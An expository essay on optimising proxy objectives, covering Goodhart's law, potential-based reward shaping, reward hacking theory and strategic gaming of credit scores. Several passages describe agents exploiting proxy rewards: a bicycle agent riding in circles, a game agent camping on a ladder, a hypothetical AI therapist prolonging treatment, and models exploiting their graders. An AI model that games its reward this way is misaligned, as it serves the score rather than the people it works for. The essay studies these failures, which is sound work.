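# Optimising a proxy when its relation to the true goal is known, and when it is not

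## What it means to know how a proxy relates to a goal

A proxy objective is a measurable quantity that someone tries to raise because what they want is harder to target directly. For example, schools work towards exam marks because they want pupils to learn, and AI companies that want helpful answers train their models towards a score that another program gives each answer. Raising the proxy can achieve the goal, have no effect on it, or cause harm. The result depends largely on what people know about how the proxy relates to the goal, and on whether they build that knowledge into the objective.

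The true objective, U, is the quantity the designer wants to be high, whether or not anyone can write it down or measure it. The proxy objective, V, is the quantity that the agent receives or measures in its place. The agent is whatever does the choosing: a person, an institution, a program. The proxy-to-true mapping connects the two. It gives the true value to expect from an option, given the option's proxy value and any other available facts about it. (Much of the literature writes G for the goal and M for the metric.)

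Designers usually use a proxy because measuring the goal itself takes too much effort. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives the example of how helpful a response is, or how accurate a claim is. People have to check such things carefully, so the company trains a reward model, a program that predicts human preferences, and optimises its predictions instead. Proxies can also be faster. A reward model can score thousands of answers while a person reads one, and exam marks are available decades before anyone can see what an education was worth. Designers also use proxies for goals that nobody can measure directly. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, start from a "regulator" who knows too little about the goal to act on it and so acts only on a metric.

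In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. The reward function scores what happens, and the policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends thinking of the reward function, in most practical cases, as a proxy for the goal rather than the goal itself. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, on training language models from human feedback, describes learned rewards as at best correlated with quality.

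Optimisation pressure is how far a search moves from ordinary options towards those with the highest proxy value. The simplest search draws n options at random and keeps the one with the highest V, so a larger n means more pressure. Researchers often measure this pressure with the KL divergence, which is a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. If p(x) is the chance of getting option x before optimisation and q(x) the chance afterwards, the divergence is the sum over all x of q(x) log(q(x)/p(x)). A search that keeps drawing until it finds an option in the top 1% by proxy value has a divergence of log 100, or about 4.6 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). Keeping the best of n draws gives a divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 0.6 nats for four draws and 3.2 for 64. OpenAI notes that ten nats would take around 60,000 draws. The divergence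 measures only how far the distribution has moved, so even when it is large, U may have risen, fallen or stayed the same.

### When U is a known function of V

Suppose the designer knows a function f such that U = f(V) for every option. Then the difficulty with the proxy disappears, because the designer can substitute:

maximise U(x) over x = maximise f(V(x)) over x

Everything on the right-hand side is computable. The transformed objective is f(V(x)). Optimisation software minimises costs by convention, so reversing the sign of this objective gives the transformed cost function. Boyd and Vandenberghe's *Convex Optimization* lists this change of sign among the routine conversions between equivalent problems. The new problem may still be hard to solve, for instance if f has many peaks, but this difficulty is computational, and more computing power helps with it.

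The designer often does not need to know f in full. They can maximise V knowing only that f is strictly increasing, because the option with the highest V then also has the highest U. The lecture notes *Convex Optimization* (Del Giorno, Lin and Srivastava, 2015) explain the minimising case, in which a strictly increasing function of a cost is lowest exactly where the cost is lowest.

An f that rises and then falls is a different matter. Take

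U = v − k v², with v anywhere between 0 and 20.

One can read v as the marks a school gains through exam practice, and kv² as the learning that the practice crowds out, a loss that grows faster than the marks do. The true value, v − kv², has slope 1 − 2kv, so it peaks at v = 1/(2k). If the school knows that k = 0.10, it should choose v = 5, for a true value of 2.5. With the same k, the true value falls to zero at v = 10 and to −20 at v = 20. If the school knows that k = 0.025, the peak is at v = 20, the end of the range, so it should simply maximise the proxy, for a true value of 10.

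How far the agent can push the proxy matters as well as the shape of the curve. A school that could never push v above 5 would do well to maximise marks under either value of k. The proxy becomes dangerous only if the school gets better at raising marks.

When options have uncertain outcomes, an increasing f can change the ranking of the options even though it preserves the ranking of the outcomes. With k still at 0.025, f increases over the whole range. A coin toss between v = 0 and v = 20 has a higher average proxy value than a guaranteed v of 9 (10 against 9), but its average true value is only 5, against nearly 7 for the guaranteed option. The designer therefore has to apply f to each outcome before averaging.

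This matters in reinforcement learning, where a policy nearly always leads to a spread of outcomes. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the exact conditions under which two reward functions rank every policy in an environment the same way. They must differ only by a positive scaling factor, by bonuses of a special form known as potential shaping, or by a redistribution of reward among possible next states that leaves the average unchanged. Applying an arbitrary increasing function to the reward can therefore change the ranking.

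### When options with the same score differ

The equation U = f(V) holds only if the proxy V completely determines the goal U, and usually it does not. For example, if the goal is learning and the proxy is a test score, two pupils may both score 70 when one understands the subject and the other has memorised past papers. f(70) would then need two different values, which is impossible for any function of V alone, because the score leaves out something that matters to the goal.

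The designer may still know the probability distribution of U among options with a given V. The average of this distribution is the conditional expectation, E[U given V]. If the designer can see only V and cares about average true value, this expectation replaces f and the problem is again ordinary optimisation. Extra observations help. For example, a teacher who also hears the pupils explain their answers can use a mapping with two inputs and tell the two 70s apart.

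A conditional expectation is always defined over some population of options. For example, the average understanding of pupils who score 70 after a normal year is a poor guide to how much pupils understand if they score 70 after buying the answers. If a search changes which kinds of options turn up at a given score, the old average no longer applies.

The same arithmetic works when the designer knows the form of the mapping but is unsure of a number in it. Suppose k is equally likely to be 0.10 or 0.025. These probabilities are the designer's prior, the weights they give the possibilities before seeing new evidence. The average of k is 0.0625, so the expected true value is v − 0.0625 v², which peaks at v = 8 with a value of 4.

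| Proxy value chosen | U if k = 0.025 | U if k = 0.10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.4 | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| 8 | 6.4 | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| 20 | 10 | −20 | −5.0 |

Choosing 8 gives the highest expected value across the two possible values of k, although it is not the best choice for either one. The midpoint between the two individual optima (5 and 20) is 12.5, and its expected value is only 2.7. An agent that maximises v with no mapping to the true goal chooses 20 and gets −5 on average. A designer who is sure that k = 0.025 and applies that mapping correctly also chooses 20, and gets −20 if k is actually 0.10.

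The opposite mistake loses much less. A designer who is wrongly sure that k = 0.10 stops at 5 and gets 4.4 when 10 was available, a loss of 5.6, whereas one who is wrongly sure that k = 0.025 loses 22.5. A designer who learns k before choosing gets 2.5 half the time and 10 the other half. That averages 6.25, which is 2.25 more than the best choice made without knowing k would average.

### Brainard's smaller steps

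Economists studied a closely related problem in the 1960s. A central bank or treasury controls one quantity, such as an interest rate, and wants to bring another to a target. The accepted view was "certainty equivalence", which holds that a policymaker can ignore uncertainty about outside disturbances and act as if the future were certain. The Bank of England paper *Caution and gradualism in monetary policy under uncertainty* traces this view to Herbert Simon and Henri Theil in the 1950s. William Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, showed that the advice changes when the policymaker is unsure how strongly the first quantity affects the second.

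Suppose the gap to close is 10, and each unit of action closes either 0.5 or 1.5 units of it, with equal chances. On average one unit of action closes one unit of gap, so the certainty-equivalent choice is 10 units. That moves the economy by 5 or by 15, a miss of 5 either way. If the loss from a miss is its square, the average loss is 25. With 8 units of action, the economy moves by 4 or by 12, the misses are 6 and 2, and the average loss is (36 + 4)/2 = 20. The smaller action gives a lower average loss even though it falls short on average. In general, the best action is the gap times the average multiplier, divided by the sum of that average squared and the multiplier's variance, so more variance means a smaller action. An article from the Banque de France explains that every extra unit of action makes the outcome more volatile, so it is better to accept a small average miss in return for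 fewer large ones.

In the school example, the best choice depended only on the average of k, so it would still be 8 if the two possible values were further apart but still averaged 0.0625. In Brainard's problem, the spread is itself a reason for caution, because squaring the misses gives large ones disproportionate weight.

Ignorance does not always call for small steps. The Banque de France article reports work by Dupraz and colleagues (2023) on what happens when firms know that the central bank follows Brainard's advice to act cautiously. The firms expect the bank to tolerate some extra inflation, so they raise prices, which adds to the inflation the bank must fight. In the limiting case, the bank ends up acting just as strongly as it would have without the caution, and inflation is further from target.

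### When nobody trusts the probabilities

Sometimes the designer has neither a function nor even a believable distribution. The data may come from conditions that no longer hold, or the prior may be little more than a guess.

Boyd and Vandenberghe describe two ways to handle uncertain constraints. The stochastic approach assigns probabilities and requires a constraint to hold with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The worst-case approach requires the constraint to hold for every possibility in a stated set, without assigning probabilities. In the school example, a worst-case chooser who allows only for k = 0.025 and k = 0.10 picks v = 5, which guarantees at least 2.5.

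This guarantee needs no probabilities, but it depends heavily on the stated set of possibilities. Adding k = 1 to the set lowers the worst-case choice to v = 0.5, with a guarantee of 0.25. If k has no upper limit, the only choice with any guarantee is v = 0, which means not using the proxy at all. The guarantee at v = 5 is also worthless if the truth is not of the form v − k v², for instance if U collapses as soon as v passes 4. Bayesian and worst-case methods both need some version of what statisticians call realizability, the assumption that the truth is among the possibilities the analysis allows for.

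Worst-case thinking can also favour stronger action. In the speech *Economic Uncertainty and the Evolution of Monetary Policymaking*, US Federal Reserve Vice Chair Jefferson (2024) contrasts Brainard's approach with "ambiguity aversion", the attempt to limit harm from uncertainties that are hard to express as probabilities. For central banks, this often calls for stronger action than they would take under certainty. For example, when inflation may prove persistent, a forceful response keeps it from settling into people's expectations. A worst-case rule steers away from the more harmful error, so using one requires knowing whether that error is doing too much, as in the school example, or too little, as for this central bank.

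### Knowing the mapping and being built to use it

"The relation is known" does not specify who knows it. The designer may know the relation while the agent does not, or the other way round. In either case, the knowledge has no effect unless it is incorporated into the objective that the agent maximises.

If k is fixed at 0.10, a designer who knows this can program the agent to maximise v − 0.10 v². The agent then picks v = 5, which gives the designer 2.5, without needing to know what the formula is for.

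Suppose the designer does not know k, but the agent has worked out from the data that k = 0.10. The agent's objective is v, so it picks 20, and the designer gets −20. The agent has not malfunctioned, because knowing k does not help it make v larger. Similarly, a teacher on a bonus for exam marks may keep drilling students while fully aware that the drilling has gone too far. So making an agent better informed about what its designer wants does not by itself make the agent pursue it.

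The designer's knowledge can also go unused. If the designer knows k but leaves v as the objective, perhaps because the scoring system is already in place, the agent still chooses v = 20. Capping v at 5 or rewriting the objective would fix this. A more ambitious fix is to have the agent maximise U itself, estimating k as it does so. An agent that does this well picks v = 5 even though its designer could not have specified that value. But the objective must then refer to U in a way that lets the agent use evidence about it, which is much harder than writing down v.

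### Goodhart's law and four ways for a mapping to break

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about UK monetary policy, remarked that a pattern seen in past data tends to break down once somebody uses it to control the outcome. Goodhart's law now refers to the broader observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once it becomes a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* describes how this typically happens. The proxy correlates with the goal across some range of policies, and optimising it helps at first, but past some point the correlation fails and further optimisation makes things worse. The paper found this pattern with high probability across a wide range of environments and pairs of true and proxy rewards.

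*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) treats the correlation between proxy and goal as only a first check. It also looks at how the expected value of the goal, among options whose proxy value exceeds a threshold, changes as the threshold rises. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises how the result depends on the gap between proxy and goal. If that gap has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a normal curve, strong optimisation can become useless. If the tail is heavier still, strong optimisation can become harmful.

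Manheim and Garrabrant sort the failures by mechanism into four variants, and each one damages a different part of the proxy-to-true mapping.

In regressional Goodhart, the proxy V is the true value U plus random error. Choosing an option for its high V also favours high error, so U tends to fall short of V. In the simple case where the error is normally distributed, a higher V still means a higher expected U, and the option with the highest V remains the best choice.

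In extremal Goodhart, the mapping holds only over a limited range, so a relation that held among ordinary options fails at extreme proxy values. Suppose k = 0.10 and the school has only seen v between 0 and 2. The true value is 0.9 at v = 1 and 1.6 at v = 2, which looks close to a straight line. A line from zero through the last point predicts 16 at v = 20, where the true value is −20. The relation can also change outright, as with Manheim and Garrabrant's wind gauge, which reads too low once the wind exceeds what it can withstand.

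In causal Goodhart, the agent raises the proxy V by some means other than raising the goal U, which breaks the link that made V informative about U. For example, a teacher who alters grades changes the metric without teaching anyone anything. Selecting pupils with high marks would not break the link, because selection does not intervene on the marks.

In adversarial Goodhart, other agents with their own goals change which options show a high V, so the mapping no longer describes the population it was based on. In the standard example, which may not be true, people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones. Once the reward was offered, dead cobras were no longer a fair sign of fewer live ones.

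*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a reply to Garrabrant's earlier version of the list, objects that "adversarial" is too broad a category to be very useful, and that the original law does not seem to be about the regressional variant. The second objection has some force. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a collapse of the statistical relationship between goal and proxy, but in their own simple model, if the goal, like the error, is normally distributed, the expected true value keeps rising steadily with the score. A designer who knows the size of the error can correct for it with a formula. A formula fitted to past data does not help against people who change their behaviour to exploit the proxy, such as those who breed cobras to collect a bounty.

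## Reward shaping: a proxy whose effect is known to cancel

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. A program rewarded only for arriving learns very little at first, because it almost never arrives. In their first experiments, they rewarded the program for riding towards the goal and set no penalty for riding away from it. The program rode around its starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, according to the passage that Klassen (2016) quotes in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. It earned reward on the part of each circle that brought it closer to the goal and received no penalty on the rest.

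Reward shaping adds bonuses to a task's own reward to speed up learning. The true objective U is the total task reward, and the proxy V is that total plus the bonuses. The designer trains the agent on V and judges it on U.

Suppose an agent riding a bicycle earns a bonus of 1 for each step towards the goal. A loop of two steps towards the goal and two steps away earns 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 2 per lap, so a hundred laps earn 200. If each step away also carries a penalty of 1, the loop earns 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 0, however many times the agent repeats it.

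Klassen gives an example that includes the task's own reward. The agent loses 1 for every step, gets 100 for arriving, and gets a bonus of 3 for each step forward. One step forward and one step back then give it 2 − 1 = 1, so an agent that shuttles back and forth for long enough collects more than the 100 for arriving. If the agent also loses 3 for each step back, the same two steps give it −2, and it does better to finish the ride.

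### Why the bonus cancels

Charging for steps away is one case of a general rule from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Let s be the state the agent is in (for the bicycle, its position, speed and lean) and s' the state it moves to. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes a reward t steps ahead count γ^t times as much as an immediate one. The designer gives every state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds this bonus to each move:

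F = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

By the theorem, the same policies are optimal with and without the bonus, for any environment and any task reward. If Φ is minus the distance to the goal and γ = 1, the bonus is the two-sided one above, +1 for a step closer and −1 for a step away.

The proof only needs addition. Over three moves, through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃, the discounted bonuses are

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)

γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)

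γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

Each middle term is added once and subtracted once, so the sum is γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). After T moves it is γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero as T grows. For tasks that end, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) gives the usual convention of setting Φ to zero in every end state. In both cases the bonuses add up to −Φ(s₀), which no policy can change because it depends only on the starting state.

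Bahrpeyma corrects a common misstatement of this result, that a loop earns no shaping reward. With γ = 0.99 and a start 10 steps from the goal, one lap of the loop earns 0.39 after discounting. Circling forever earns 10 in total, the same as riding straight to the goal. The shaping reward therefore favours neither, and the agent's choice between them depends on the task reward.

So the designer knows exactly how the proxy V relates to the true goal U: U = V + Φ(s₀). Adding a constant cannot change a ranking, even a ranking of averages over uncertain outcomes, so the agent can maximise V directly. The designer can know this without knowing how the environment works or what any policy would score on U. Φ cancels completely even if it is badly chosen, for example if it points the bicycle away from its goal.

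Ng and colleagues also proved that the potential form is necessary, in a particular sense. As *Robusta* (2021) restates the result, for any bonus of another form there is some environment and some task reward for which no policy that is optimal with the bonus is optimal without it. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) helps explain why, by proving that a bonus must come from a potential if its total depends only on the starting state and not on the route the agent takes. Any other bonus gives a larger total on one route than on another from the same start. One can then invent a task in which the route with the smaller bonus has the higher task reward, but by less than the difference in bonuses.

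Other bonuses can be harmless in particular cases, such as the one-sided bonus on a one-way road where the bicycle cannot turn back and the only task is to arrive. The necessity result applies to a designer who wants a guarantee without knowing the environment or the task reward. Jenner and colleagues show that learning which moves are impossible does not usually help such a designer. As long as the agent may be able to control which of the remaining states it reaches next, the potential form is still the only kind of bonus that is safe for every task reward.

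### What happens during training

In Q-learning, the agent keeps a table of the future reward it expects from each action in each state, and corrects the table as it goes. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) proved that an agent with a potential-based bonus makes exactly the same corrections as an agent that gets no bonus but starts with Φ already added to its table. The potential therefore works as a first guess about how promising each state is, which the agent can revise with experience. More experience does not remove the effect of a one-sided bonus, because that bonus is part of what the agent is trying to collect.

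Wiewiora notes that an agent whose initial estimates are too low may still take time exponential in the number of states and actions just to find the goal.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested both kinds of bonus on small grid mazes, where the agent sees only the squares near it and has to find the one opening in a wall or in a line of lava. With a one-sided bonus for reducing the straight-line distance to the goal, the agent failed to learn the task in all 20 runs, and after training it went round in loops in almost every episode. When the same distance was used as a potential, the agent learned the task in all ten runs on the wall maze and seven of ten on the lava maze.

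That potential did not help, though. Agents with no bonus did about as well on the wall maze, and nine of ten learned the lava maze. With a potential based on the length of the shortest path around the obstacles, all ten runs learned the lava maze, and they learned faster. But when the agents had a narrower view, three of ten runs with this potential never learned the wall maze, while every run without a bonus did. The authors could not find the cause.

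In the lava maze, a bonus that cancels over a whole episode can also mislead an agent at a single step. Φ is negative everywhere except in the lava and at the goal, where it is zero because reaching either one ends the episode. Halfway to the goal, a step into lava therefore earns an immediate bonus of about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earns about 0.12. Entering the lava and reaching the goal earn the same total bonus, so no optimal policy enters the lava. But an agent early in training is far from optimal, and Khabibullaev and Dandekar found that 53% of early training episodes ended in lava with the straight-line potential, against 23% with no bonus.

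### Paying for a means as if it were an end

A potential-based bonus rewards the agent for moving from one state to another. Many proxies instead reward the agent for being in a promising state, and these rewards do not cancel. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) uses a very small example to show how much damage these rewards can do.

The example has three states. In the common state the reward is 0, and an agent that tries to leave succeeds with a small probability ε at each step. It then reaches the instrumental goal, where the reward is −1 per step and it can stay or move on. Moving on takes it to the terminal goal, which gives a large reward M and immediately returns it to the common state. The true objective is the long-run average reward per step. The best policy is always to move, and the worst is to move to the instrumental goal and stay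 there, which gives an average of −1.

Let ε = 1/98 and M = 100. An agent that always moves spends 98 steps on average in the common state and one step in each of the others, so a round of 100 steps earns 99. Suppose the proxy reward equals the true reward except at the instrumental goal, where the proxy reward is M/20, or 5.

| Policy | True average | Proxy average |
|---|---|---|
| Always move | 0.99 | 1.05 |
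| Stay at the instrumental goal | −1 | 5 |

The agent that maximises the proxy stays at the instrumental goal forever and gets the lowest possible average true reward. A smaller error would have the same effect, as long as the proxy reward at the instrumental goal is above about 1.01, roughly 1% of the terminal goal's reward.

Theorem 1 of the paper makes this general, within the three-state example. It uses the value of a state, which is how much reward above the long-run average an agent can expect from that state onwards if it acts optimally. The instrumental goal has a negative reward but a high value, because it is one step away from M. A proxy "conflates" reward and value to degree β if, apart from a shift and a change of scale, it equals

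(1 − β) × reward + β × value

The theorem holds for any minimum degree of conflation β above zero. If M is large enough and ε is small enough, every policy that maximises the proxy has a true average of −1. In the proof, M > 9/β² and ε < β/3 are sufficient.

The proof comes down to one comparison. Write r̂ for the proxy reward. Staying at the instrumental goal beats moving on when

r̂(instrumental) > (r̂(common) + ε r̂(terminal)) / (1 + ε)

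Suppose the proxy reward of the common state is zero. As ε shrinks, the agent reaches the terminal goal less often, and the right-hand side shrinks to a tiny fraction of M. The value of the instrumental goal stays close to M, so a fixed share β of that value eventually exceeds the right-hand side.

The theorem shows that for a given degree of conflation, there is an environment extreme enough to make it ruinous. But if the environment is fixed first, a small enough error does no harm. With M = 100 and ε = 1/98, the threshold for β is about 2%. Below it, the best proxy policy is still to always move, and the true average is 0.99. Just above it, the true average drops to −1.

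Marklund and colleagues expect the same problem in other environments where the agent can only rarely visit the states with the highest reward but can often visit states that have high value and give well below average reward. Their theorem does not cover such environments, but they give some suggestive examples. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player climbs a ladder on the way to a key. Other researchers trained an agent to play it with a learned reward, and the agent stayed at the top rung. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive compulsive disorder that gets credit each time a patient resists a compulsion for a minute. A cured patient stops coming, so the therapist would get more reward by repeating the exercise forever. Rewards learned from people's choices are prone to this problem because someone may choose vegetables for the health benefits and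 not for the taste.

### Why one error is harmless and the other ruinous

The same values can be used safely in the three-state example if they enter as a potential. Let Φ be each state's value measured from the common state, so it is 0 for the common state, about 97 for the instrumental goal and about 99 for the terminal goal. With no discounting, shaping adds 97 for arriving at the instrumental goal and 2 for moving on to the terminal goal, subtracts 99 for returning to the common state, and adds nothing for staying in any state. These terms sum to zero over a full round, so the two policies in the table keep their true averages of 0.99 and −1. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) applies this fact, that shaping leaves the total reward around a loop unchanged, to average reward in general.

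Here the designer adds the whole value of each state to the reward as a potential-based bonus, and this does no harm. Mixing in 3% of the same values as a bonus for each step spent in a state gives the worst possible result. So the size of an error in the reward is a poor guide to how much harm it will do. The agent loses the potential-based bonus when it leaves the state, so the total never grows beyond a fixed bound. It collects the per-step bonus again at every step, and over a long enough run even a small one outweighs a large reward that comes rarely.

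The two bicycle bonuses also differ in this way. Both are meant to encourage progress, and their designers may agree exactly on which positions are better, but the one-sided bonus rewards the bicycle again each time it loses progress and regains it.

### Proxies that can never mislead

Potential-based shaping is safe because U and V rank all policies the same way. A simpler proxy might also be safe if it ignores some distinctions between policies but never reverses one. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) studies when this is possible. It calls a pair of reward functions hackable if one policy can score higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. Otherwise the pair is unhackable, and any change of policy that raises the proxy leaves the true reward the same or higher. The two rewards don't have to agree exactly, because one can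 score two policies equally where the other doesn't.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. If the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen, the proxy and the owner's true reward are an unhackable pair, because no plan scores higher than another on the proxy while cleaning fewer rooms. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms.

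Ignoring differences in importance can also be safe or unsafe. Suppose the proxy gives 1 for every room. If the true values are 1, 1.5 and 2, the pair is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the pair is hackable. The attic and bedroom together then score higher than the kitchen on the proxy, 2 to 1, even though their true value is lower, 2.5 to 3.

These results assume that the robot picks one of eight fixed plans. If its actions can be random, even the first proxy fails. A robot that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the attic 90% of the time, scores 0.9 on the proxy and 1.9 on the true reward. A robot that cleans only the attic scores 1 on both, so it does better on the proxy even though its true reward is lower.

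Skalse and colleagues prove that when all stochastic policies are allowed, meaning policies that may choose actions with any probabilities, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one of them is constant across policies or both rank every policy in the same order. A constant proxy gives the agent nothing to optimise, and a proxy with the same ranking does not simplify the true reward.

The argument is simplest when the agent can toss a weighted coin at the start to choose which of two policies to follow throughout. Suppose a pair is unhackable and neither reward is constant. Then some policy is best on both rewards and some policy is worst on both. A coin that picks the best policy with probability p, and the worst otherwise, can produce any expected score between the two. For any other policy, one value of p matches its true reward and one matches its proxy reward. If these were 0.3 and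 0.5, a coin with p = 0.4 would score higher than the policy on the true reward and lower on the proxy, so the pair would be hackable. The two values must therefore be equal for every policy, so both rewards give the same ranking. For agents that cannot remember a coin toss, the paper proves the same result differently, using the fact that expected reward is linear in how often the agent takes each action in each state.

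Restricting the policies helps only if the restriction is severe. Skalse and colleagues show that it is not enough to consider only policies that are close to optimal on the proxy, or only those that are nearly deterministic. Both sets still contain a continuous range of small variations in every direction, so the same proof applies.

If the set of policies is finite and at least two of them behave differently, every reward function does have an unhackable partner that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. A designer can find one by gradually altering the true reward until it is about to reverse the order of some pair of policies. The pair must tie before it reverses, and at that point the altered reward no longer distinguishes those two policies but ranks no pair in the opposite order. The deterministic policies in a finite environment form a finite set, so the cleaning robot with its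 eight plans could have an unhackable proxy. But the theorem only guarantees that some unhackable proxy exists. The designer still has to check the one they have, because a natural choice can easily fail, as it did when the kitchen was worth 3.

The test is also very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. One misranked pair of policies is enough to fail it, even if no search would ever lead an agent from one to the other. In the three-state example, if the proxy has a degree of conflation of 1% and is shifted so that the common state has a proxy reward of 0, an agent that never leaves the common state averages 0 on both rewards. An agent that lingers at the instrumental goal for 200 steps on average before moving on averages 0.32 on the proxy and −0.33 on the true reward. The proxy and the true reward rank these two policies in opposite orders, so the proxy is hackable, yet maximising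 it fully still gives the best true policy. If training stopped partway, the agent might end up with the lingering policy instead.

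## Scoring people who can game the score

Borrowers who know what raises their credit score open accounts, shift balances and time their payments to raise it. This changes the relation between the score and repayment, whereas the relation between a shaped reward and the task reward doesn't change in this way. This is the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law, and AI models that exploit the programs grading them do something similar. Here U is the borrower's true quality, which the lender wants to estimate, and V is a score that the borrower can raise by spending effort or money.

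Whether the lender can correct for gaming depends heavily on how much borrowers differ in the amount they inflate their scores. If everyone inflates by 20 points, the lender can subtract 20 and recover the true scores. If half inflate by 0 and half by 40, the average inflation is still 20, but a borrower who shows 700 could have a true score of 700 or 660. Subtracting 20 gives 680, which is wrong by 20 points for every such borrower.

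### When the lender knows what gaming costs

Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, work out how a lender who knows the cost of gaming can correct for it. The lender fits a linear formula to clean training data, meaning records of past borrowers who had no reason to manipulate anything. The formula multiplies each of a borrower's characteristics by a number (its slope), then adds up the results and a constant (the intercept). The lender publishes the formula, and each new borrower alters their reported characteristics to maximise the prediction minus the cost of altering them.

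Suppose each monthly transaction through a borrower's account adds 2 points to the score, and making *a* extra transactions is as much trouble to the borrower as losing 0.1*a*² points. The trouble of adding one more transaction grows with each one and reaches 2 points at ten, so the borrower stops there, having gained 20 points for trouble equivalent to 10. A lender who keeps using the old formula now overestimates every borrower by 20 points, which Hennessy and Goodhart call Goodhart bias. In general, if a characteristic has slope *b* and altering it by *a* is as much trouble as losing (*c*/2)*a*² points, borrowers alter it by *b*/*c*, which adds *b*²/*c* to the bias. Here *b* is 2 and *c* is 0.2, so the bias is 4/0.2 = 20.

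The lender can remove the bias by lowering the intercept by 20. This doesn't change anyone's incentives, because an extra transaction still earns 2 points. Everyone therefore still makes ten of them, and the predictions are as accurate as if nobody could manipulate the score. The borrowers gain nothing from the extra transactions, which are still as bad for each of them as losing 10 points, but anyone who stopped making them would get a score 20 points too low.

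### Testing each formula on the data it would produce

Subtracting a constant works only if everyone's score rises by the same amount. Hennessy and Goodhart also consider costs that depend on the percentage by which someone alters a figure, which they think may be more reasonable for things like financial statements. If altering a true figure x by an amount a costs (c/2)(a/x)²x, a firm facing slope b inflates the figure by the fraction b/c. Large figures then grow by more than small ones, so the lender has to change the slope.

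Suppose c = 1, and the clean data give a slope of 2 and an intercept of 0. A firm whose true figure is 10 should get a prediction of 20. If the lender publishes a slope of 2, the firm inflates its figure by 200%, to 30, and gets a prediction of 60. The lender might notice that figures have tripled and cut the slope to a third of its old value, 2/3. But the firm then inflates its figure by only 67%, to 16.7, and gets a prediction of 11.1. This is too low because the lender corrected for the larger manipulation that the old slope caused.

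Hennessy and Goodhart's procedure avoids this mistake. The lender picks a candidate slope and calculates what each borrower in the clean data would have reported under that slope. The lender then applies the slope to these calculated reports and compares the predictions with the recorded outcomes. After doing this for many candidates, the lender publishes the slope that fits best.

| Candidate slope | Figure the firm would report | Prediction | Error |
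|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 60 | +40 |
| 2/3 | 16.7 | 11.1 | −8.9 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

With a slope of 1, every firm doubles its figure, which exactly offsets the halved slope whatever the true figure is. In the transactions example, the same procedure leaves the slope unchanged and lowers the intercept by 20. Hennessy and Goodhart suggest the procedure could also help with other kinds of cost, or with borrowers who differ from one another.

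A correct slope does not always exist for a characteristic that counts against the borrower, such as debt. With c = 1 again, a slope of −0.5 leads people to hide half their debt, so each unit of true debt lowers the prediction by 0.25. A steeper slope leads them to hide so much more that each unit lowers the prediction by less. No published slope is therefore correct if a unit of true debt should lower the prediction by more than 0.25.

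Lenders can also refit the formula each time borrowers respond to it. In the example with the firm, this works eventually. The slope goes from 2 to 2/3, then to 1.2 and 0.91, and settles at 1. But Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, simulated a case with three characteristics, chosen to show how standard methods can fail. A policymaker who refitted on all past data had to announce over a thousand formulas to get close to a stable one. When the policymaker refitted on only the latest data, the formula never settled, and the weight on the most easily gamed characteristic kept swinging between high and low.

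### What ridge and lasso do about gaming

Statisticians often penalise large slopes, because a formula with large slopes may be fitting chance patterns in the training data. Ridge regression in effect limits the sum of the squared slopes, and lasso limits the sum of their absolute values. Hennessy and Goodhart show that both methods also reduce gaming, though neither was designed to do so.

If costs are quadratic and c is the same for every characteristic, the Goodhart bias is the sum of the squared slopes divided by c. Ridge limits that sum, so halving the limit halves the bias. Lasso corresponds to a cost that is almost zero for altering a characteristic by up to one unit and prohibitive beyond that. Everyone then alters every characteristic by about one unit, and the bias is the sum of the absolute slopes.

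Tightening the penalty is still a rough remedy, because it shrinks useful slopes along with the bias. Lowering the intercept removes the bias completely without changing the slopes. When the cost of manipulation depends on the percentage change in a figure, the link between the bias and the penalties weakens, because the bias then also depends on each borrower's true figures. Hennessy and Goodhart call standard penalties inappropriate in this case. Lasso can also drop the wrong characteristic. Björkegren and colleagues give an example with two characteristics, in which the more predictive one is much easier to game. As the penalty tightens, lasso drops the hard-to-game one first, because it selects characteristics only by how well they predicted before anyone had a reason to manipulate them.

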